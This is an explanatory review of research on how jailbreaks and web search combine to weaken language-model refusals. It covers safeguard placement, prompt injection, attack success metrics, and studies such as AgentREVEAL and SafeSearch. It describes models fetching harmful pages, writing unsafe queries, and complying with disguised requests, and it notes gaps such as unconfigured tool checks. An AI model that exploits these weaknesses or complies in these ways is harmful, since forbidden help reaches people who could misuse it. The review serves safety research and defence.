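# How jailbreaks combine disguised requests with web search, and how the defences work

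## How a model with web search answers a request, and where its safeguards sit

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A model learns from text collected up to some date, so on its own it has no information about later events. To fill this gap, the companies behind the chatbots have connected them to search engines. This is a form of retrieval, in which software fetches outside text, from the web or a store of documents, and gives it to the model.

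The same companies forbid their models to produce certain things, such as help with biological weapons or a private person's home address. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop forbidden output, whether trained into the model or placed around it. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce forbidden output. Often it is a disguised request, which is a forbidden request worded or formatted so that a filter doesn't recognise it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, point out that today's safety training was designed for models that answer without outside text. In their tests, models gave more harmful answers when retrieval was on.

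### From the question to the answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the Claude models, shows a sample record of a web search for the answer to a harmless question, when the mathematician Claude Shannon was born. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to that company's research models, shows the same order of events, a search call with its query and then an answer with links to its sources.

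An input filter can check the user's message before the model answers. The filter is usually a classifier, a smaller model that sorts text into permitted and forbidden. When the filter in Microsoft's cloud service blocks a message, the developer's program receives an error instead of an answer.

If the message passes, the model can answer from what it learned in training, refuse, or write a search query. A refusal comes from the model itself, which developers train to decline some requests. The model can refuse at this point or after it retrieves the pages. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when the facts are settled. The model in the sample searches for "claude shannon birth date", although Shannon's birth date seems to be a settled fact.

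The model, not the user, wrote those four words, and a separate safeguard can check them before they are sent. Microsoft sells such a check under the name "tool call". A query this short shows little of the user's purpose, so the check has little information to judge. Developers can also restrict what the model may do with web addresses. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the safety report for a product that browses the web on long research tasks, says the model may not build arbitrary addresses. This prevents a hostile page from tricking the model into sending out a user's password as part of a link.

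Once the search engine returns its results, a source blocklist can remove some of them. Anthropic lets a developer list either the domains to exclude or the only domains to allow, but not both in one request. OpenAI lists a blocklist among its deep research product's safeguards against forbidden content and the exposure of personal data. Blocking by domain is predictable and takes little computation, but it doesn't stop a bad page on a site that nobody has listed.

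The remaining results go into the model's context, which is all the text the model can draw on while it writes. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every search result goes in. In newer versions, the model first writes and runs a short program that removes irrelevant material. Anthropic built this step to save tokens, the words and parts of words in which a model takes in text. The sample record for the Shannon question shows 6,039 tokens of input. The step is not a safety filter, because it selects for relevance and a relevant page can still be forbidden. Search results also stay in the context for later turns, so a page the model fetched for one question is still there when the user asks the next.

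A check on tool output, the text that a search or browsing tool returns to the model, belongs at this step. Microsoft calls it a "tool response" check. Both of Microsoft's tool checks are in preview, work only for agents (models that act through tools over several steps) and do nothing until a developer switches them on. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of a developer who sets an agent to scan for violent content in the user's message and the final answer, but sets nothing for the tools. Because the agent's settings fully override those of the underlying model, neither the search query nor the returned pages are scanned. Microsoft's troubleshooting list gives this missing configuration as a cause of harmful content passing through tool calls and responses.

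The model may repeat this loop several times. Anthropic estimates that a single-fact question takes one to three searches and comparative research takes ten or more. The model then writes its answer, in this case that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia.

An output filter checks the answer before or while the user sees it. In Microsoft's service, a filtered answer can arrive incomplete, with a code that gives the reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more elaborate system. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then judges the flagged answers and blocks those above a risk threshold. For higher-risk uses, another set of classifiers monitors the numerical activity inside the model as it writes. If the pattern suggests that harmful text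 is coming, the system pauses the answer until a second check clears or blocks it. Some output filters, called exchange classifiers, judge the answer together with the request that led to it.

Account monitoring works on a longer timescale. OpenAI escalates accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, to look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get the same forbidden help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a further measure short of a ban, in which the model itself refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky.

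Developers and researchers have put more effort into some of these positions than others. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most defences intervene before the model computes anything, while a minority monitor afterwards. Nawal and colleagues divide answering with web search into four stages (writing the query, retrieving the document, adding it to the context, and generating the response) and argue that safeguard work has focused mainly on the first and last. The two middle stages determine what outside text reaches the model and in what form.

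### Instructions and web pages in one stream

A person who looks up a birth date can tell their question apart from the encyclopedia's text. Ordinary software keeps a similar separation between commands and data. Databases were long vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which mark the field's contents as data so that the database cannot run them as a command.

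Language models have no equivalent. David C explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The system prompt, the user's question and the retrieved page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model only predicts the next token. Developers can label the retrieved text, and they can train the model to give instructions priority over anything in the data that resembles an instruction. Both measures help, but neither creates a firm boundary between instructions and data, because the labels are more tokens in the same sequence and the training only makes the model less likely to obey the retrieved text. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never have the kind of complete fix that SQL injection has.

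Web pages can affect a chatbot's response in two ways. The better-known one is that the model can treat a sentence on a page as a command. The other is that the page's text may affect whether the model refuses a request, even if the text contains no commands. A refusal is a sequence of predicted tokens that training has made likely after certain kinds of input, and adding several thousand tokens from a web page changes that input. Testing is needed to find out whether the model still refuses.

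David C recommends that developers limit the damage with fixed rules outside the model instead of hoping for a cure. For example, a rule could cut a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This is good advice for an agent that can send email or spend money. It helps less when the answer itself is the harm, because a chatbot needs no special privileges to write it.

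### Who the attacker is

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the danger is to other people if the model gives the user what they want. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker writes a web page, email or other outside text and hides instructions in it that the model reads and follows, usually at the user's expense. OpenAI's deep research card lists two harms of this kind: a wrong answer, such as a recommendation for the wrong product, and a leak of private information from the conversation.

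This difference determines where a safeguard has to be. Microsoft scans the user's message for jailbreaks, and scans both the message and tool output for injected instructions. The techniques overlap a good deal. Four of the attack classes Microsoft lists for users, including role-play and encoded text, also appear in its list for documents. An attack can also use both routes, since the person who sends the request may have written the page the model fetches.

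Companies use different names for these attacks, which makes published results harder to compare. Microsoft calls jailbreaks "user prompt attacks". OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override instructions from the developer or OpenAI, and reserves "jailbreak" for prompts that get around refusal training to obtain harmful help.

Models can give harmful answers without a disguised request or a planted instruction. Nawal and colleagues gave models openly harmful requests together with real, unmodified web pages, some of which argued against the harmful behaviour. Those pages contained no hidden instructions for a scanner to detect.

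### Two meanings of "filtered content"

"Filtered" can mean two things, and search affects them differently. It can mean that the model learned the material in training, but a refusal or an output filter keeps it from the user. It can also mean that developers removed the material from the training data, so the model never learned it.

A jailbreak can release material the model has already learned without any help from the web. If the model never learned a fact, a jailbreak cannot release it, although the model might work it out from other things it learned or make something up. A search tool can fetch the missing fact from the web.

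OpenAI processes the training data for GPT-6 Astra partly to reduce the amount of personal information in it. OpenAI also says it has long trained its models to refuse requests for a private person's home address, even when the address is on the internet. Once a model can search the web, filtering the training data no longer keeps the address out of reach, so protection depends on the model's refusal and on any blocklist and monitoring the company has added.

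### How evaluators score harm

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

An attack's measured success rate depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Nawal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, grade each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and counted a 3 or higher as a success for the attack. They chose a graded scale because retrieval often produces partial compliance, which a yes-or-no label would hide. Across eight open-weight models with no outside text, the mean grade was 1.80 and the attack success rate was 28.7 percent. Comparing this no-retrieval baseline with the same models' results on the same requests with search shows how much the web pages contribute to harmful answers.

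Two human annotators regraded 400 of the answers to check GPT-4o's grades. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.79. A second model regraded about 800 answers and put 92.1 percent of them on the same side of the cut-off as GPT-4o had. Nawal and colleagues still recommend using the grades to compare conditions and not as an absolute measure of harm, which seems right.

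The number of attempts matters as much as the scoring rule. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An attack that works 1 percent of the time succeeds at least once in fifteen tries about 14 percent of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so this formula underestimates their chance of success. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests, averaged per query. On a different set of attacks from the testing company Gray Swan, the estimated attack success rate over fifteen attempts per scenario was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results indicate a robust model, but they give very different impressions of how robust it is.

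OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests on the model without the classifiers used alongside it in ChatGPT. The results measure how often the model itself refuses, so they are weak evidence of how often a ChatGPT user's jailbreak would succeed.

An attack success rate also counts trivial and disastrous successes equally. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that runs from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into a real attack and how easy it is to discover. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the finding would have been serious then. Today it rates 0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

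An answer copied from public web pages may still add something new, because search products are built to gather scattered facts. OpenAI's deep research card notes that facts about a person that reveal little separately can together give an unexpectedly full picture of their life.

Evaluators have to decide what counts as a safe response, and refusal is only one possibility. OpenAI has moved its training from hard refusals towards "safe completions", in which the model gives whatever help it can within the rules, and it now scores whether an answer breaks policy instead of whether the model declined. Anthropic takes another approach, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Its classifiers check the request for biology tasks and the output for harmful material, and when one fires, the system hands the request to Opus 5, a model with less ability in biology, which still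 gives the user an answer. A test that counted only refusals as safe would mark many such answers as failures.

It would also reward a model for refusing everything. SecureBio, an organisation that tests biological safeguards, scores both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused and let through 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2 percent and let through 99 percent. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting that people with ordinary questions about their lab results would be diverted to the weaker model. The August 2026 update cut those diversions by about 85 percent.

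## How search changes the rate of harmful answers

Most of the models researchers have tested give harmful answers more often when they have search results in their context. The increase varies widely, and a few models hardly change. Most of the direct comparisons use models from 2023 to early 2025, so their percentages don't describe the chatbots people use in late 2026.

### Harmful questions with Wikipedia attached

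The simplest test is to ask a model the same harmful question twice, once alone and once with a few documents. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) did this with 5,592 questions and eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four versions of Meta's Llama. (RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation, is a common technical name for answering with retrieval.) The questions asked for harmful material without disguise. For each question, a keyword search picked five paragraphs from the English Wikipedia of June 2024, and the model had to answer from them. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, then labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

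Without documents, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3 percent of the questions. With documents, the figure was 9.2 percent. An obvious suspicion is that Wikipedia supplied the harmful material, and sometimes it did. An and colleagues had two models check the paragraphs, and in 5.3 percent of the five-paragraph sets both models flagged at least one paragraph as unsafe. When a set like that came up, Llama-3-8B gave an unsafe answer 31.5 percent of the time. But it also did so 7.9 percent of the time when all five paragraphs were safe, and safe sets were far more common:

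0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About 82 percent of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came when the retrieved paragraphs were safe. Adding documents also raised the number of risk categories in which the model gave unsafe answers from 7 to all 16.

Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with documents. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6 to 11.4 percent with safe paragraphs, and the rate for one version of Mistral's 7B model rose from 20.5 to 35.0 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Zephyr, a variant of Mistral without the safety training, stayed at about 38.5 percent because it refused few requests even without documents. Google's Gemma-7B seemed to get slightly safer, but it also refused 22.2 percent of the harmless questions in a separate test. It was bad at using documents in general, and a model that can't extract an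 answer from a page will look safe on any test that counts only harmful answers.

A weakness of the experiment is that only the model with documents was told to base its answer on them, so some of the increase may come from that instruction and not from the documents. An and colleagues also tried a version that let the model use its own knowledge as well, and the unsafe rates were nearly the same, but that version still told the model to use the documents.

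In tests, attack prompts that could jailbreak models without documents worked less well once the documents were in the context. Combining a disguised request with a search tool is therefore not necessarily worse than using either alone.

### Wikipedia compared with the open web

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared no retrieval, Wikipedia and web search on GPT-4o-mini and four small downloadable models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The agents decided whether to search. The harmful requests were 200 short prompts from XSTest and 250 tasks from SafeArena, an existing test set for web agents. A grading model, Prometheus, scored the answers.

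On SafeArena, the five models refused an average of 84 percent of requests with no retrieval, 63 percent with Wikipedia, and 60 and 61 percent with the two web agents. On XSTest, the averages were 97 percent with no retrieval, 80 percent with Wikipedia, and 78 and 83 percent with the web agents. Nearly all of the decline happens between no retrieval and Wikipedia, although Yu and colleagues describe it as consistent as access gets broader.

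Yu and colleagues found that giving Llama 3.2 a single Wikipedia document produced most of the drop in refusals. Going up to ten documents per search over several searches lowered refusals only slightly more. An and colleagues also saw a change with one document, but in their tests more documents made things noticeably worse.

A model with web search may answer requests it would otherwise refuse, but those answers aren't always harmful. On XSTest, Llama 3.2 refused 98 percent of requests without retrieval and 88 percent with web search, yet its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.88 out of 5, so many of the new answers must have been harmless. On SafeArena, GPT-4o-mini's score fell further, from 4.59 to 4.10 with Wikipedia and to about 4.0 with web search.

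The paper claims that agents with retrieval often behave less safely than "uncensored" models without it, meaning copies with the refusal behaviour removed. Its tests of social bias support this for several models, but the evidence on harmful requests is much weaker. Mistral's web agents had lower safety scores than the uncensored model on SafeArena, and so did a Llama 3.2 agent in an extra test that matched Wikipedia passages by meaning instead of keywords, but each gap was less than a tenth of a point. The other agents had higher safety scores than their uncensored versions.

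Yu and colleagues also tried the easy fix of telling the agent to consider ethics before each search and to check its answer afterwards. For one of the web agents, this raised average refusals on SafeArena from 60 to 75 percent, reversing well over half of the drop caused by search. The paper's verdict that such prompts fail therefore seems a bit harsh, though the agent still refused less often than the same models without retrieval.

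Search also reduced refusals less in larger models. The smallest of four Gemma models, with 1 billion parameters, refused 82 percent of SafeArena requests on its own and 24 percent with access to Wikipedia. The largest, with 27 billion, fell from 91 to 70 percent. On 250 harmless prompts, web search made no significant difference to Llama 3.2's safety score, so search seems to affect safety mostly when the request is already harmful.

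### Agents that write their own queries

A model that can decline to search has one more chance to avoid giving a harmful answer. *SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this choice helps. It tested each model in three ways: with no search, with pages always attached (using the user's request as the query), and as an agent that could choose not to search or write up to three queries of its own. All pages came from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Another language model, GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether each answer was harmful.

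The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on two of the paper's three test sets. StrongREJECT contains 313 plainly harmful instructions. The WildTeaming sample contains 500 requests disguised with jailbreak techniques such as role-play.

| Model | StrongREJECT, no search | StrongREJECT, pages always attached | StrongREJECT, agent | WildTeaming, no search | WildTeaming, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
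| Qwen-2.5-3B | 31.3 | 70.4 | 52.7 | 87.0 | 87.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.3 | 51.0 | 27.3 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 8.8 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Mistral-NeMo-8B | 1.9 | 11.4 | 11.2 | 56.3 | 54.9 |

Zhan and colleagues say that search agents are up to twice as harmful as their base models. That describes Qwen-2.5-7B well, but it overstates the effect for the 14B model, which was no worse as an agent on StrongREJECT, and understates it for Mistral, whose rate of harmful answers rose almost sixfold from a very low starting point. Being able to choose whether to search clearly helped the Qwen models, which did much worse when they were given the pages regardless.

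The WildTeaming columns are the most relevant to disguised requests. The models answered most of these requests without search, and search changed the rate by about two points at most. For models this easy to fool, the disguise accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. Search could make a bigger difference for a model that resists disguises better, but these results can't show whether it would.

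On the plainly harmful requests, agents gave the fewest harmful answers when they didn't search and the most when they wrote at least one unsafe query. Across the agents, the correlation between unsafe searching and harmful output was 0.75. An agent already inclined to comply is also more likely to write an unsafe query, so we can't tell from the correlation whether unsafe queries cause harmful answers.

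Research agents can also answer requests that the underlying model refuses, as Shen, Zhou and colleagues point out in *COMPASS* (2026), citing earlier work by Chen and colleagues.

### What training to search does to refusals

Many search agents get extra training through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question, can search as needed, and gets a reward if its final answer is correct. The reward usually doesn't depend on whether a query was harmful, so this training could plausibly weaken the refusal behaviour the model learned earlier.

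Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Is Unsafe*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B in this way and then gave them 299 harmful instructions. The search training barely changed the models' refusal scores. On a scale from 0 to 100, Qwen scored 91.8 before the training and 92.5 after it, and Llama's score also stayed about the same. Both models refused because of their earlier instruction training. Versions without instruction training scored only 38.5 and 31.0 after the same search training.

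The trained Qwen model often refused and then searched for something harmless on the same subject, such as the legal consequences of a crime. But 18.7 percent of its queries were harmful when it searched a local copy of Wikipedia, and 23.4 percent were when it searched the web. Its refusal score hardly differed between the two sources, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that the open web adds little. Under attack, refusal scores fell by up to 60 percent of the distance to those of models without instruction training, and answer-safety scores by up to 82.5 percent.

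Training a model to search can weaken its refusals, but the outcome depends on the model and the training recipe. When Zhan and colleagues trained the same Qwen model to search using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 27.3 to 36.3 percent. With a different algorithm, GRPO, the rate fell to 20.0 percent, possibly because the GRPO runs also held the model closer to its starting point. Shen and colleagues tested agents trained only for correct answers and found more harm than in untrained agents, with the average rising from 52.1 to 57.8 percent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 43.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would therefore have to measure the effect each time they train a model to search.

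### Newer models

Results from 2026 are more limited and harder to interpret. Nawal and colleagues found in *Relevance as a Vulnerability* that six closed models mostly shifted in the same direction as the open ones, but usually by far less. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) found in *RAG-Safety-Bench* that on-topic pages without the harmful answer had a mixed effect across five open models. This only partly supports An and colleagues' finding with safe documents.

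*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested some more recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1, Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Each of 296 harmful requests came with a link to a page that directly helped with it. The researchers recorded whether the model fetched the page and then whether its answer was harmful. For requests in English, Claude Haiku 4.5 fetched the page 21.3 percent of the time and gave a harmful answer in 44.4 percent of those cases, or roughly 9 percent of all requests. GPT-4.1 fetched the page 46.3 percent of the time and gave a harmful answer in 46.7 percent of those cases, or roughly 22 percent of all requests.

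These numbers show that fairly recent models will fetch a harmful page and use it. Making the requests in six other languages raised the average fetch rate across all ten models from 46.9 to 67.4 percent. The numbers don't measure what search adds, because the study lacks a no-retrieval baseline. The test was also a hard one, because the researchers chose the most helpful pages they had for each request.

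Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *WildSEEK*, compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with and without search. These are the newest models with a proper comparison. The questions came from real conversations with chatbots, so most of the people asking had no harmful purpose. The share of answers with practical details that could enable harm was 4.74 percent without search and 4.41 percent with it. The researchers tested only for a decrease and found one only for Gemini. This agrees with Yu and colleagues' result on harmless prompts, but it is weak evidence about what happens when someone is trying to get forbidden help.

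None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5. It is reasonable to guess that search changes the rate of harmful answers less in the strongest current models than in Llama-3-8B, since larger models and models with firmer refusals usually changed less. That guess is uncertain, because GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in An and colleagues' tests, and its rate of unsafe answers still tripled with safe documents.

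### Rewarding safe queries as well as safe answers

One way to fix training that rewards correct answers but ignores safety is to add safety to the reward. Zhan and colleagues did this in their paper SafeSearch, using a training method of the same name. They mixed 79,168 ordinary questions with 12,204 requests from the WildTeaming training set. On an ordinary question, the model gets one point for the correct answer. On a WildTeaming request, a judge model scores the final answer −1.5 if it is unsafe and from 1 to 4 if it is safe, depending on how helpful it is. Explaining the law or suggesting a safer alternative therefore scores higher than a flat refusal.

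The new part is a reward for each search query. A safe query earns 1 and an unsafe one costs 3.5, with slightly less weight on later queries. For a properly formatted answer after up to three queries, the total is:

reward = 0.5 × [answer score + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

Here each v is the value of one query, or zero if the model didn't make that search. Suppose the model gives a safe answer with a helpfulness score of 3 after a single query. The reward is 1.505 if the query was safe and about 1.483 if it wasn't. The difference is tiny, but the query's share of the reward arrives at the end of the query, which probably helps training connect that share to the query and not to everything that follows.

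On Qwen-2.5-7B, the method reduced the rate of harmful answers from 36.3 to 0.2 percent on StrongREJECT and from 87.3 to 1.9 percent on the disguised requests in WildTeaming, compared with the agent that Zhan and colleagues had trained only for correct answers. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same or rose slightly. The paper's headline figure, a cut of over 90 percent, applies only to this model. On Qwen-2.5-3B, the rate on WildTeaming fell from 88.6 to 48.9 percent.

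Zhan and colleagues also removed parts of the reward to see what each one did. These are the 7B results on their third test set, 919 harmful requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark:

| What the training rewarded | Harmful answers (%) | Helpfulness of safe answers (1–4) | Requests that led to a search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 32.4 | 2.55 | 72.8 |
| Also safe answers | 3.0 | 1.84 | 15.3 |
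| Also safe and helpful answers | 8.9 | 2.42 | 41.9 |
| Also safe answers and safe queries | 2.6 | 1.81 | 31.9 |
| All of these (SafeSearch) | 2.2 | 2.69 | 21.8 |

Rewarding safe answers alone removed most of the harmful ones, but the model learned to refuse bluntly and mostly stopped searching. Adding a reward for helpfulness brought back useful answers along with some harmful ones, and the query reward then removed most of the harmful ones. The query reward is therefore useful mainly because it lets the model stay helpful without giving as many harmful answers. Much of the improvement still comes from searching less. SafeSearch searched on 21.8 percent of these requests, compared with 72.8 percent for the agent trained only for correct answers.

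There are two reasons to expect smaller gains elsewhere. The training requests and one of the test sets both came from WildTeaming, so the model had trained on disguises like those in that test. The judge that scored the tests also appears to be the one that supplied the rewards, so the model may have learned to write answers that this particular judge scores well.

Shen and colleagues tested the method again with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Averaged over the three test sets, the rate of harmful answers on Qwen-2.5-7B still fell sharply, from 52.1 percent for the untrained agent to 20.0 percent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell only from 27.3 to 24.8 percent. The Llama agent improved on disguised requests but got worse on plainly harmful ones, and its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT nearly doubled, from 10.2 to 19.8 percent.

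Shen and colleagues were promoting a rival method, COMPASS, so they had little reason to make SafeSearch perform as well as it could. COMPASS explores many possible sequences of searches, finds the first step at which a sequence becomes risky, and trains the model to prefer a safer step there. It used 2,000 harmful requests, compared with about 12,000 for SafeSearch, and its average rates of harmful answers were 18.0 percent on Qwen and 14.6 percent on Llama. Llama without search gave harmful answers 19.1 percent of the time, so COMPASS, unlike SafeSearch, brought the Llama agent below that rate.

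## Why relevant pages weaken refusals

An and colleagues found that even safe Wikipedia paragraphs can lead a model to give unsafe answers, so harmful pages can't be the whole reason that search weakens refusals. Researchers have proposed four main causes. The page may supply the harmful answer. Its topic may lead the model to use harmful material it learned in training. A model may be less likely to refuse a request once it has fetched a page for it. Finally, long inputs of any kind may weaken refusals, because much safety training used short ones.

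The cause matters because it determines which safeguards can help. Blocking harmful pages, for example, does nothing about material the model has already learned.

### The AgentREVEAL experiment

When a model runs its own search, the query, the page and the timing all vary at once. Nawal and colleagues designed AgentREVEAL, the experiment in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, to vary them one at a time. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and had a language model write search queries for each. GPT-4 then scored the returned pages from 1 to 5 on relevance, which is how closely the page's subject matches the request, and on stance, which is how far the page would fulfil the request if a model gave it as an answer. A page with stance 1 opposes the request, for instance with warnings or counter-arguments. At stance 2 it discusses the subject without providing what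 the request asks for, and at stance 5 it provides all of it.

For each request, the researchers kept only pages with a relevance of at least 3, and at most one page per stance level. This left 1,405 real, unmodified pages. A human annotator who rescored 300 pages without seeing GPT-4's labels agreed with them fairly well (weighted kappa of 0.72 for stance and 0.81 for relevance).

Eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters answered the requests in four ways:

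- with no page, as the no-retrieval baseline
- with the page's text pasted into the prompt
- by fetching the page with a tool and answering in the same turn
- by fetching the page on a harmless instruction and receiving the harmful request only in the next turn, a design the paper calls DEFER

The text of the page was identical each time. The table shows each model's mean score on GPT-4o's 1-to-5 harm scale. The last two columns show further tests in which the model fetched a page that opposed the request or one on an unrelated subject.

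| Model | No page | Pasted in | Fetched | Fetched first, asked later | Opposing page, fetched | Off-topic page, fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.94 | 2.83 | 3.22 | 2.81 | 2.64 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.97 | 3.03 | 3.45 | 3.18 | 2.90 | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.68 | 2.59 | 3.07 | 2.82 | 2.65 | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.92 | 2.70 | 2.64 | 2.43 | 2.10 | 1.68 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.02 | 2.24 | 2.46 | 2.17 | 1.97 | 1.36 |
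| Granite-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.77 | 2.32 | 1.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.78 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Phi-4-mini | 1.17 | 1.52 | 1.67 | 1.55 | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Average | 1.80 | 2.47 | 2.66 | 2.44 | 2.25 | 1.72 |

Fetching a relevant page raised the average from 1.80 to 2.66 and the attack success rate from 28.7 to 47.1 percent. Pasting in the same text raised the average to 2.47, so more than three quarters of the increase occurred without a tool. Fetching was significantly worse than pasting for five of the eight models and made no clear difference for the other three. The Llama results are hard to interpret because 47 percent of that model's outputs after fetching were further tool calls, not answers.

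### Pages that supply the answer

Harmful pages lead to more harmful answers. In AgentREVEAL, the answers' average harmfulness score rose from 2.25 with opposing pages to 2.91 with pages that provided everything the request asked for. Most of that increase appeared with pages that only discussed the subject, which averaged 2.73. Pages that provided part or most of the answer averaged 2.71, and pages with a complete answer scored just 0.18 points higher than those that only discussed the subject. The comparison is imperfect because pages with different stances also differ in length, source and authority.

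Yu and colleagues tested the same explanation by improving their agent's search. On a fact-checking test, the share of needed documents among the top five results rose from 16.8 to 49.7 percent, yet the agent's safety scores got no worse and were often slightly better. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the fact-checking test used ordinary claims, so the improved search may not have been any better at finding answers to harmful requests.

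Some evidence from newer systems suggests that retrieved pages add dangerous knowledge. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of hazardous scientific requests, gave Gemini Deep Research a content-harm score of 3.01 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a score of 2.33. It attributes the difference to knowledge the model didn't have on its own. But a deep research agent also works through many more steps than a chatbot, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the pages.

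### The topic and what the model already learned

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models wrote from safe paragraphs. In some, the model had used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. In others, it had added harmful material from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. The researchers suspected that safety training doesn't carry over well to summarising sources, and that once a model treats a topic as acceptable, it draws on everything it has learned. Yu and colleagues similarly suggested that retrieved text shifts the model's task from judging a request to combining information.

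The opposing pages in AgentREVEAL are the best test of this idea because they contain little that would help with the request. They still raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25, which Nawal and colleagues call the Safe Source Paradox. The score rose for seven of the eight models, though the increase was statistically reliable for only five. The increase is clearer as 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 5 than as the 25 percent the paper reports, because percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1.

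Off-topic pages brought the average down to 1.72, slightly below the baseline. These pages covered dangerous subjects (cash-machine malware, an illegal drug and a software flaw), but not the subject of the request. A dangerous page therefore weakens refusals only if its subject matches what the user asked for.

To find out where the harmful details came from, the researchers examined 100 requests for each of two Qwen models. An opposing page made the answer more harmful in 26 cases for the 7B model and 28 for the 14B model. In those cases, the pages scored about 2 on the harm scale and the answers more than 4. About nine in ten three-word sequences in the answers did not appear on the page. On its own, this is weak evidence about where the details came from, since any paraphrase produces new sequences.

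A better comparison used text that each model wrote for the same request when it had no page and its refusals had been removed. The answers shared more words with this text than with the page in 11 of 14 cases for the 7B model and 10 of 11 for the 14B model. This fits the idea that the harmful material came from training, but the samples are very small.

The researchers also measured the probability that an answer would begin with a word typical of refusals:

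| Page in the context | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Opposing page | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Opposing page with its harmful-topic words replaced | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Off-topic page of the same length | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Replacing the topic words restored most of the lost probability of refusal, even though the page still argued against the request. This result is the most direct evidence that the page's topic matters more than its stance.

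Still, the drop probably overstates how often the models stopped refusing, because a refusal can begin with an ordinary word. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) found that when models used tools to examine images, 52 percent of their refusals began by describing the image, compared with about 19 percent without tools. A Qwen model given a web page may likewise describe the page before refusing. It is also unclear how Nawal and colleagues chose their test cases. They describe 50 requests per model for which the opposing page had increased harm, but report only 26 and 28 such requests in the pool they came from.

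### RAG-Safety-Bench finds a smaller effect

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the topic explanation separately and got different results. For their benchmark, RAG-Safety-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harmful questions whose answers were in particular Wikipedia articles. The experiments used 346 of these questions, covering 20 kinds of harm. Five open models answered each question with no documents, with the article that contained the answer, with on-topic articles that didn't contain it, and with random articles on safe subjects. The researchers kept only questions for which GPT-4.1-mini found no answer in the on-topic articles.

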